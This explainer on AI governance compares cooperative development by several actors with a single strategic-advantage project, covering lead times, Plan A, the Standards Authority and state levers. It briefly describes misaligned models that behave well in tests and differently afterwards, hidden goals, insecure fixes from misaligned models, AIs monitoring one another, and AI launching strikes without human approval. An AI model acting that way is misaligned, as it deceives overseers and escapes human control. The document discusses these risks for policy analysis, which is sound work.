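# Cooperative development of advanced AI by several actors versus a single AI project

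## What are the two approaches, and how do they differ?

Advanced artificial intelligence could come from cooperative development, in which several developers work under shared rules, or from a strategic-advantage project, a single central effort that a state or a small alliance runs to build the technology first and stay ahead. The choice between them is a question in AI governance, the study of how laws, institutions and agreements can steer the technology.

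Supporters of both approaches share much the same fears. AI that can do the work of scientists and engineers could help someone design a new pathogen, give its owner more power than any court or parliament can check, or act on goals that nobody meant to give it. The two sides disagree about whether such AI is safer when several actors develop it cooperatively or when a single project does.

### Terms

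Both approaches concern transformative AI, meaning AI that can replace a human remote worker in any economically or scientifically important task. A system that writes excellent software but cannot run a research programme does not qualify. Superintelligence is a later stage, in which AI is far more capable than people.

Alignment is the work of making powerful AI reliably do what its developers intend. Nobody knows how hard this will be, so strategists describe the possibilities on a scale from 1 (easy) to 10 (impossible). At levels 1 to 3, established methods are enough, mainly training a model on people's ratings of its answers. At levels 4 to 7, developers need techniques that are still experimental, such as probes that inspect a model's internal workings. At levels 8 and 9, they need fundamentally new ideas. The middle levels are awkward for governments because a badly aligned model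 may behave well in tests and differently afterwards, and ordinary product regulation relies on tests.

The timeline is the time left until transformative AI exists. Strategists usually call it short if it is under five years, medium if it is five to twenty, and long if it is more than twenty. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from below human ability to far above it. Longer timelines tend to go with slower takeoffs, because AI is already fairly capable, so if transformative AI is still decades away, progress from here has to be gradual.

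The offence-defence balance describes how easy it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm. In computer security, for example, defending a country's networks requires thousands of separate organisations to install a fix, by legal means and at their own expense, while an attacker needs one working tool and one victim that has not installed it. Short timelines tend to favour offence because defenders need time more than attackers do. Hard alignment also favours offence, since people cannot safely build their defences out of AI they do not trust.

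A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Much of the argument for a single project depends on whether AI could ever provide one, which is disputed.

The last of these is model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A thief who copies them can run the model without repeating the enormous investment that produced it. Developers take this danger seriously enough to delay training. Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, said the company was delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. Amodei's main reasons were to guard the weights better and to improve the model's alignment.

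### Cooperative development

In cooperative development, several developers build advanced AI under shared rules, with government as partner or regulator, and none of them seeks dominance. The rules may be national laws, international agreements or both. A government may only regulate, or it may enter a public-private partnership, in which the two sides share work, money, facilities or information while the developers stay in private hands. Some versions include soft nationalisation, where a government gradually gains control over private developers through contracts, rules and pressure, without taking ownership. The approach excludes outright nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of a company or its assets.

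Supporters assume that dangerous AI will eventually spread, so they try to lengthen the lead time, which is the gap between the day careful developers have a capability and the day careless or hostile actors have it. During that gap, the careful developers use their own AI to create defences against engineered diseases, make software more secure, find ways to check whether other AI systems are aligned, and build forecasting tools that help officials see a crisis coming. This work is meant to prepare society before careless or hostile actors get the dangerous capability.

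Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls this kind of programme defensive acceleration and would leave most of it to private initiative. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy, instead pictures a responsible developer building defences for the government and getting trustworthy AI into important economic roles before dangerous AI can fill them. Both count as cooperative development, but objections to Buterin's version may not apply to Karnofsky's.

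### The strategic-advantage project

A strategic-advantage project is a centralised project, run or controlled by a state or a small alliance, that aims to reach advanced AI first and keep a decisive lead. Some supporters think offence will have such a large advantage over defence that no lead would give defenders enough time, so any plan that eventually lets dangerous AI spread would fail. Others think rival powers, especially China, will not keep agreements about such a valuable technology. They therefore expect a race that someone will win, and want a democracy to win it.

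In most versions of the single project, the United States and its allies would gather talent, money and computing power in one place, either by nationalising the leading developers or by controlling them so closely that ownership hardly matters. They would hold competitors back with export controls on advanced chips, and perhaps with cyber operations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued for such an effort because he thinks advanced AI will arrive soon and the pressure to race is too strong to escape. The economist Samuel Hammond offers more of a forecast than a recommendation. He expects power over AI to centralise because the alternative is widespread destructive misuse.

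Supporters of a single project want it to produce aligned AI, answer to an elected government, and use its lead to keep dangerous systems out of circulation. They also point out that one organisation can change course faster than a dozen, and can do as much alignment research as its leaders see fit without a competitor overtaking it. But if spies or a faction subvert the project, or if its AI turns out to be misaligned, there is no second careful developer to fall back on.

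Much of the disagreement depends on guesses about whether anyone can contain dangerous AI capabilities for long and whether rival states would bargain over them in good faith. Someone who thinks containment will fail can still favor either approach. If capabilities spread regardless, a single project cannot contain them either, so it needs a lead big enough to police everyone else.

A third option is a moratorium, an international halt to AI development above a set level of capability. Governments would enforce it by controlling advanced chips and large training runs, with inspections to check that each was complying. They might impose it at once or agree in advance on triggers, such as AI becoming able to fully automate AI research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and the campaign group PauseAI support a moratorium, and the plan *A Narrow Path* proposes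 one lasting twenty years. Few supporters intend it to be permanent. It is meant to allow time for alignment research and for institutions to catch up, after which development could resume, possibly on the cooperative model. Enforcement is the obvious difficulty, because a halt that only careful developers obeyed would give the lead to the others.

### Three questions that come apart

The two main approaches differ in how many projects there are, how far the state controls them, and whether the aim is dominance. In cooperative development, several projects operate under partial state control, and none aims for dominance. A strategic-advantage project is a single effort to achieve dominance, almost entirely controlled by the state. Other combinations are possible, though people often argue as if the three features of each approach had to occur together.

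| Arrangement | Number of projects | State control | Is dominance the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several private firms under regulation | Several | Limited: rules, tests, reporting duties | No |
| A few favoured firms tied to government | A few | Substantial, through contracts and security rules, without ownership | Depends on the government |
| A merged international laboratory | One for all member countries | Shared between governments | No, though members may want to stay ahead of outsiders |
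| A national project | One in the country | Full or nearly full | Usually |
| One dominant private firm | One, after rivals drop out | Little or none | Yes |

A national project that aims at dominance is the clearest case of a strategic-advantage project, and regulated private firms are the clearest case of cooperative development. The remaining rows mix features of the two approaches. A merged international laboratory would be a single project, meaning any arrangement in which only one organisation in a country or bloc is allowed to build the most advanced AI, but its members might have founded it to prevent any of them from dominating. A dominant private firm would have the ambition of a strategic-advantage project but no state backing. The favoured firms could fit either approach. A government that ties three companies to itself by contract may use them to build defences and share the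 results, or to race a rival, in which case it is pursuing dominance with several projects.

Keeping the columns separate also helps in assessing the arguments, because people tend to use an objection to one column against a whole row. For example, some worry that a national project would provoke China. The aim of dominance is presumably what would do so, and much of the objection would not apply to a single American project that accepted foreign inspectors and shared its results. The worry that competing firms cut corners on safety to ship first is about the number of projects, and it applies to peaceful companies as much as to belligerent ones. The fear of unaccountable power is harder to assign to one column because it depends on both number and control, and neither a government monopoly nor a private one would do much to relieve it.

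### From the singleton to theories of victory

The idea that one power might control the world's most important technology is older than the present AI industry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its lasting name, "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory.

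A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or a moral code that had spread everywhere and enforced itself. It can contain people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does. In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, notably arms races, that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. Bostrom also outlined the strategic-advantage project some twenty years early, seeing that one agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI and use it to stop everyone else from catching up.

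Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton could go bad and be hard to correct. A bad state has neighbours that can overtake it, take in its emigrants, invade it, or show its citizens that life could be different. A bad singleton would have none, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever: "All the eggs are in one basket." Trying to create a singleton by force while others still have significant power could also do great harm. Bostrom added that trying to prevent one could be harmful too, and he thought it more likely than not that some kind of singleton would form eventually.

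The concept describes where the world might end up but gives a minister little guidance on what to do now. By 2024, writers on AI governance were addressing this with the "theory of victory", a phrase from military planning. A theory of victory for AI combines an endgame, a state of the world in which the risk of an AI catastrophe is negligible and stays so, with a plausible account of how to reach it. Three such theories became prominent. The first is an indefinite moratorium. The second is an "AI leviathan", a well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that has the power to enforce safety on everybody. The third is defensive acceleration, in which defensive uses of AI keep outpacing offensive ones.

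Cooperative development is roughly the practical programme that goes with defensive acceleration, and a strategic-advantage project is one way to build a leviathan. Several powers could also set up a leviathan by agreement, without any of them winning a race, if each feared what would happen otherwise.

People proposed both approaches to the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. Even before 1945, the physicist Niels Bohr had tried to interest Roosevelt and Churchill in an understanding with the Soviet Union that would prevent an arms race. Soon after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament everywhere outside its own alliance, by war if necessary. Neither happened. The comparison with AI is imperfect in one important respect. An American monopoly on the bomb might have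 been tyrannical, but bombs do not copy themselves or have goals, so nobody had to worry that they would disobey.

### Altman's three endgames

In October 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the same options at a staff meeting as three proposals for developing superintelligence safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The article, which first reported the remarks on 19 October, cites two people who knew what Altman had said. His remarks to staff do not amount to a company strategy.

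One possible outcome is an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Developers would continue their research but would have to accept inspection and safety limits once a model passed some threshold of capability. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the affair, notes that Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed such a body in May 2023. The inspectorate would be closer to a registry if it could not hold back a release or enter a laboratory to examine an unpublished model, and the article lists both powers among the questions still unsettled.

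Another possible outcome is a merger, in which the main laboratories would combine or pass their most advanced work through one institution that supplied models to the participating countries. Altman called this the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who years ago suggested an AI counterpart to CERN, the European physics laboratory. However, Hassabis's formal proposal of July 2026 was for a standards body and did not involve a merger.

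In the scenario that made headlines, one firm gets AI that can improve itself, grows rich and powerful from it, and uses that power to cut its rivals off from computing hardware. It "melts everyone else's GPUs", the processors used to train and run AI. Altman named this the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, but the name is unfair to him. Huxiu points out that in 2022 Yudkowsky used the burning of all GPUs to illustrate how much power it would take to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, and said at the time that he was not recommending it.

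Altman favoured the inspectorate. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes him as saying of the single dominant firm, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He told staff that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to push for, and that it could not afford to lose ground to competitors in the meantime. The second remark is more informative, because the inspectorate and the merger both need many companies or governments to move together, while a dominant firm needs nobody's consent. If every developer prefers an inspectorate but none will slow down until one exists, their behaviour looks much like that of firms trying to win.

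The list also omits a national project, the arrangement Aschenbrenner wants, though it includes inspectors, a merged laboratory and a dominant company. This may be because the speaker was a company's chief executive, who has reasons not to dwell on an option in which the state takes over the company. The American government had taken a step of its own earlier that month, when President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. According to The News International, the task force's early work concerns how companies should report breaches, hacks and models that go rogue. This is fairly ordinary regulation, though it is unusual to put an intelligence chief in charge of it.

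On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said publicly that they want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In the statement itself, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI also defends having several developers, on the ground that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". On the number of developers, at least, that puts OpenAI on the side of cooperative development.

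### Who is building it

A frontier developer is an organization that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In late 2026, three clearly qualify: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of the investor Nathan Benaich's yearly AI survey, describes the frontier as a contest between these three. All are American, although Google DeepMind is based in London.

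China comes next, and the gap is small. Its leading developers mostly release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. In September 2026, a Mozilla report put these models about four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap also seems small in practical use, though benchmarks can make a follower look closer than it is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, from the Beijing companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI, can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. They did not think the same of DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in January 2025.

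How much a four-month lead matters depends on takeoff speed. If AI improves gradually, the leading country has better products and somewhat better weapons but does not dominate other countries. If AI begins to speed up its own development, it might advance more in four months than in the previous several years, and the same lead could become decisive. Open weights complicate both cases because no inspectorate can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

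Whether an arrangement counts as a single project also depends on which country is judging it. The US government could decide on its own to merge the three leading developers, creating a single American project with Chinese competitors a few months behind. It could also keep them separate, under shared rules and in close partnership with the government. Americans would call that cooperative development, but Chinese officials would see three American companies at the frontier and an intelligence chief in charge of the task force, and might find it hard to distinguish from a national project.

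## How is development by several actors meant to keep people safe, and where does it break down?

The safety case for cooperative development depends on careful developers turning each new capability into a defence, and getting it to the people who need it, before careless or hostile actors gain the same capability.

### From a capability to a defence

Suppose a careful developer trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in widely used software. Before release, the developer's staff and independent testers discover what the model can do. The developer secures the weights and restricts the dangerous ability to vetted users. It then gives early access to the people who maintain browsers, operating systems and power networks, who use the model to find flaws, write fixes and send them to millions of machines. By the time someone less scrupulous trains, steals or downloads an equivalent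 model, most of the flaws it could have found are gone.

Biodefence follows the same steps more slowly. A model that could help someone design a pathogen can also help design vaccines and diagnostic tests, or screen orders sent to DNA manufacturers. But people still have to run trials, build factories and fit air filters in schools, and AI speeds up design far more than building.

Alignment research produces methods, which are easy to copy. If one developer learns how to detect hidden goals in a model, the others can adopt the technique within weeks, though they have a reason not to if it makes their models slower or more expensive. Decision support means using AI to forecast and analyse events, so that officials notice a crisis earlier and know which defence to fund. It is easy to promise that this will help a great deal, and it could, but the benefit is hard to measure.

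Being ahead is worth much less if alignment is hard, because a misaligned model that writes security fixes could leave openings in them.

### Nine months against twelve

Suppose careful developers get a capability 9 months before attackers do, and a defence against it takes 12 months from that same day to reach everyone who needs it. For the last 3 of those months, attackers have the capability and some of their targets have no defence. The period of exposure is the time it takes to spread the defence minus the developers' lead, or zero if the lead is longer. The 9 and 12 months are invented, and for most threats nobody has good estimates of either period.

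Exposure is usually partial, so a count of months alone is a poor measure of it. If protection spreads at a steady rate over 12 months and developers have a 9-month lead, a quarter of the targets are still unprotected when attackers catch up, and protecting them all takes another 3 months. That exposure is equivalent to about 0.4 months with nobody protected. With a 4-month lead, two thirds of the targets are unprotected when attackers catch up, and protecting them all takes another 8 months. That is equivalent to 2.7 months with nobody protected, about seven times as much. For a lead of L months and a longer spreading time of D months, the total is (D − L)²/(2D), so each further month of lead lost adds more exposure than the last.

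| What happens | Lead time | Time to spread the defence | Months of exposure | Equivalent months with nobody protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 9 | 12 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Thieves copy the weights in month 4 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Better security and later publication add 2 months | 11 | 12 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Defenders get the model 2 months sooner, and automatic updates save another month | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

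Defensive acceleration, the programme of speeding up protective technology, is attractive because it doesn't require slowing AI down, as the last row shows. Other ways to shorten the spreading time include stockpiling equipment, approving vaccine factories in advance and agreeing beforehand who will pay. To lengthen the lead, developers can guard their models' weights and delay publishing them, and governments can restrict exports of advanced chips.

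In practice, defences spread unevenly. A large bank may install a security fix within days, while a small hospital may take years, and attackers can choose to target the hospital. The calculation that assumes defences spread at a steady rate therefore probably overestimates how well defenders are protected.

### Several systems and outside checks

Having several developers also provides redundancy. If one company's model has a hidden fault, a rival's model or an outside evaluator may catch it. If three checkers each miss a given fault 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But developers train on much the same text, copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff, so they surely miss some of the same faults, and the true figure is higher. Outside evaluators help most when they use different tools and do not depend on the developer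 for their next contract.

Having more developers also creates more chances for something to go wrong. If each model independently has a 5% chance of a dangerous fault, the chance that at least one has a fault is 14% with three models and 79% with thirty. Redundancy helps only if the safe systems can contain the faulty one. They might well contain a rogue agent on a company network, but they would have much more trouble with an engineered virus that had already been released. The right number of developers therefore depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, and people often disagree about the number because they disagree about that balance.

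### Who builds the defences?

The approach of Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, relies least on any particular developer. In his 2023 essay on defensive acceleration, he favoured technologies that protect people without requiring anyone to decide who the good actors are, such as cleaner indoor air, provably secure software and better tools for checking claims online. But such inventions need buyers, and few people pay to prevent an epidemic. They also do not lengthen the lead time. In 2025 Buterin added an emergency measure to lengthen it by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

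Holden Karnofsky puts more trust in companies. He thinks one or a few responsible developers near the front may be enough to keep people safe, even if nobody performs especially well. This works only if those developers are as responsible as they believe they are. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, which sees itself in roughly this role.

In interviews in 2023 and 2024, Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and global risks, described a larger role for AI itself. Large numbers of AI systems would do research under supervision and check one another, and honest AI advisers would offer judgements that governments and the public could verify. Rival powers might trust such advisers enough to reach agreements they could not reach otherwise. This would help nearly every defence spread faster, but people need trustworthy AI before they can use it to establish trust.

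None of the three says much about who should own the developers, which is the main question in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025). In this model, one or more companies build advanced AI under government safety rules, and people and governments worldwide may buy their shares. The host government can block a dangerous product or halt development until the company meets safety standards, but it promises not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares. Some shares could carry more votes than others, and any one country's holding might be capped at, say, 20%. Putting data centres in several countries would make seizure harder.

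Bostrom argues that property law is older and sturdier than a treaty organisation created for AI would be. China's government might also race less hard against a company in which it held a stake. Bostrom calculates that even if every American had an equal share in a nationalised project, ownership would be more unequal worldwide than share ownership is now. The Gini coefficient (0 for perfect equality, 1 for total inequality) would be about 0.96, against perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 now. This is a fair point against national projects, but being less unequal than they would be is a low standard.

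Open Global Investment does not directly add to lead time, and Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or several. If there are several, a company that refuses to sell something harmful may leave the market to a competitor, which Bostrom counts as a reason for having one company or very few. In the one-company version, governments could subsidise the leader and restrict its rivals' access to chips, and the leader could buy those rivals. This version is hard to describe as cooperative development, because it is a single project listed on the stock market.

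### Plan A

In July 2026, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five colleagues published a much more detailed plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. They call it Plan A and present it as a year-by-year story of what they think governments should do. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, just before a race would have produced superintelligence, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

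*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a sympathetic account by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the deal would work without trust. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres open to each other's auditors. The planners think they could find 98.5% of existing chips. They estimate that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very quickly.

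Existing Chinese and American companies keep training and selling models, but under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most gifted humans and use those models to work on alignment. The plan deliberately builds in redundancy by having AIs from other companies and countries watch each model and report anything suspicious to people.

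Almost all the research is public, including code, experiments and training runs, and outsiders can pay to run their own experiments. Only the weights and some sensitive data stay private. Because no company can keep a new algorithm to itself, none gains much by rushing to find one, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Openness also lets independent researchers check developers' safety claims. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by someone who had just spent months assessing the risk of AI companies losing control of their models, welcomes the idea because it would make good rules much simpler to write and enforce.

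Karnofsky's version depends on responsible developers staying near the front. Under Plan A, no legitimate developer leads the others, and the plan tries to put all of them ten years or more ahead of anyone working in secret. If the chip count is right, ten years is enough time to spread almost any defence. But the planners guess, very roughly, that about two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under full openness, compared with 14% if researchers stayed sealed inside the data centres. They accept the leak because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

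### The Standards Authority

In late 2026, developers were preparing a far more modest arrangement. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, an idea from Demis Hassabis, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The model is FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies provisionally called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) explains that such a body could let competitors coordinate on safety without any of them having to slow down alone.

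*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Authority's duties. The Authority would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. By October the plans also included support for independent evaluators working inside the companies, according to *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路* (龙).

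The three companies had wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. According to Stan, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

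The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but part of the working group doubted that it had the resources to test the newest ones and wanted additional tests. The group had not decided whether the Authority should run these tests itself or commission them, or how to avoid duplicating the government's work.

Membership is also unsettled. The Authority would decide which models count as frontier models, and the planners expect to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of evaluations. That is awkward because nobody can recall an open-weight model that later turns out to be dangerous. But if the planners included those developers, three companies with closed models would be helping to write the rules for competitors that release their model weights.

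### How long is the lead now?

Anyone with enough hardware can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is a reasonable measure of lead time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap by how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

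Other measurements give longer leads. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI put the average lead since January at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the secret tests probably measure ability better. Chinese models have trailed American ones by a similar margin, averaging seven months since 2023 and ranging from four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI.

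Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, the strongest open-weight model on computer security tasks, matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. If a defence takes 12 months to spread, the closed models' lead leaves 5 to 6 months of exposure.

Sometimes attackers can find a flaw by studying its fix. When the maintainers of the Firefox browser correct a flaw, they may publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, and anybody can compare it with the old code. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that researchers there gave GLM 5.3 such fixes, and the model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. The fix protects users only once they install it, and attackers need very little of the time between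 publication and installation.

Defenders have a good response when the target is software. If an attack costs about $1,000, so does a test attack, and a software maker can attack its own product every week and repair the flaws it finds. Developers can start this defensive work before they release their models, so the true lead may be longer than a comparison of released models suggests. Firefox's maintainers could also shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it. But while finding flaws is cheap, somebody still has to install the fixes at a small hospital, and that may take longer than the whole lead.

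The reply is weaker for biology. Vaccines and ventilation take years to deliver, far longer than a lead of three to ten months. Defenders would have to begin before the dangerous model exists, as Buterin recommends, or keep the relevant abilities out of open-weight models. The second option would require the cooperation of Chinese developers, who publish most of the leading open-weight models.

### When one actor breaks ranks

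Competition tempts developers to skip testing, since skipping two months of it can get a product to customers two months earlier. Supporters of cooperative development answer that the damage is limited as long as other developers have models of similar strength, because those developers can study the careless developer's product, warn people about it and build defences. They argue that nobody could do this if a single project were careless.

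That answer assumes somebody notices the cheat before it gets far ahead. If AI can improve itself quickly, that might not happen, and Plan A could make the problem worse. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* concerns what would happen if the deal collapsed after the world had spent years building data centres. Under the plan, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The planners themselves estimate that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also know every algorithm the two governments had banned, and a cheat could start using them all at once.

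Kokotajlo and colleagues propose "mutually assured compute destruction" as a remedy for this problem. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, within American reach. The chips would work only while they received encrypted permission from the other country. If one side broke the deal, the other would cut off permission and destroy that side's data centres.

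Forethought points out that the incentives are the reverse of those in nuclear deterrence, which the name recalls. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace between nuclear powers by discouraging them from striking, but under Plan A a government has to strike to enforce the deal, and the same fear would hold it back. If China caught the United States cheating, it could destroy American data centres and expect to lose its own, or it could leave them alone and join the race. To stop the United States from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then would make up most of the economy. It would have to decide within days. It is hard to believe that any government would do this, and Forethought even suggests that reliable AI systems might have to launch the strike without human approval.

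An alternative is to freeze the growth of computing power and let software improve slowly, so that an actor who cheats has less to exploit. But software advances leak more easily than chips do, and smaller, cleverer models may reason in ways people cannot read. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but would start with the freeze, because governments can add data centres later and would find it very hard to demolish them. The objection also matters less to someone who thinks an ordinary race would almost certainly end in disaster, because speeding up that race would change little.

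In an online discussion of Plan A that its creators joined, one critic argued that open research might produce an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, in which case controlling large data centres would no longer help. The critic would allow only vetted researchers to see such work, much as the American government restricts knowledge of nuclear weapons. The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge safety claims. Another participant noted that if only the American and Chinese governments had the algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. The plan's creators said they were open to stricter limits if there were the political will for them. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists or how soon somebody would find it, and the dispute depends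 on both.

### Weak or captured rules

Shared rules can also fail when no one can enforce them. Stan notes that the Standards Authority's planners have not said what it could do to a developer that ignored its standards. FINRA is a misleading model here because American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A standards body that developers can leave, with no regulator above it, has much less power to punish them. In July, when federal oversight still seemed likely, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warned that such a body's design would determine whether it worked.

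Critics fear two kinds of regulatory capture. Some expect the companies to go easy on themselves, and Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Zuckerberg and Huang complain that stricter AI regulation would burden newer developers and protect established ones. The same body could have both problems if its tests were easy for its founders but expensive for everyone else. One person who had worked with an earlier industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation mainly to have an answer when people worry.

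Voluntary promises are easier to obtain. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, 4 December 2026). A shared set of commitments is useful because critics can hold the competing companies to it, but it adds no lead time unless somebody checks that they comply.

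Defenders of the cooperative approach reply that weak rules can be a first step. Incident reports and certified auditors would give a later regulator evidence and trained staff, and a legislature can make a working standard compulsory more easily than it can invent one. Evaluators who answer to a government or to the public are harder to capture than a body run by the developers, and Plan A's open research would let thousands of outsiders look for problems that official inspectors had missed. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards may not be enough. In several of the failures they imagine, monitoring makes the evidence available, but regulators defer to the companies and officials approve a model because they have convinced themselves it is safe.

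## How can a government steer private developers without owning them?

A government that wants more than voluntary promises from frontier AI developers can use its purchases of their AI, its export controls and its emergency powers over industry while the companies stay in private hands. It does not need to wait for the industry to found a standards body. The same powers can support a public-private partnership or soft nationalisation, depending on how many the government uses and how forcefully.

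### Nine levers and the law behind them

The American government has at least nine ways to steer private developers without owning them, listed here from mildest to strongest. The order is rough, because a harsh export control can hurt a company more than a government shareholding does.

| Lever | Legal power | What it lets the state control | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Voluntary agreements; the Defense Production Act for compulsory reports | What officials know about models and training runs | The company's decisions |
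| Procurement | The freedom of any buyer to choose suppliers and terms | How officials may use the models they buy | Sales to everyone else |
| Security requirements | Contract clauses and security clearances | Who handles weights and secret work | Developers without government contracts |
| Outside testing | Voluntary agreements, unless Congress makes it compulsory | How early officials learn of a dangerous ability | The release itself |
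| Approval before release | A new statute | Whether and when a model reaches the public | Foreign models and weights already public |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Access by foreign countries and foreign nationals | Use by Americans at home, at least on paper |
| Compulsory orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Which orders a company fills first, and where scarce goods go | Probably, products the company does not make |
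| Equity stakes | A deal with the company, often on doubtful spending authority | Votes or vetoes, depending on the terms | Daily research |
| Direction of research | Research contracts and secrecy rules | Topics and publication of the work it funds | Privately funded research, and staff who resign |

Information sharing is usually voluntary, but a president can make it compulsory. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the Biden administration issued an order in 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, that required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump rescinded the order on the first day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

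Governments usually impose security requirements through contracts. A developer that wants classified work has to obtain clearances for its staff and protect its computers to the government's standard. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the US president also told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to work with developers on securing data centres. Such help may be the most valuable a government can give to cooperative development, because officials generally know more about foreign spies than a software company does.

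Outside testing gives officials early warning but no power to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposal under which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to test frontier models before release but could not block them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the results. Such a rule is effective only if the centre has enough staff and tools to finish in time.

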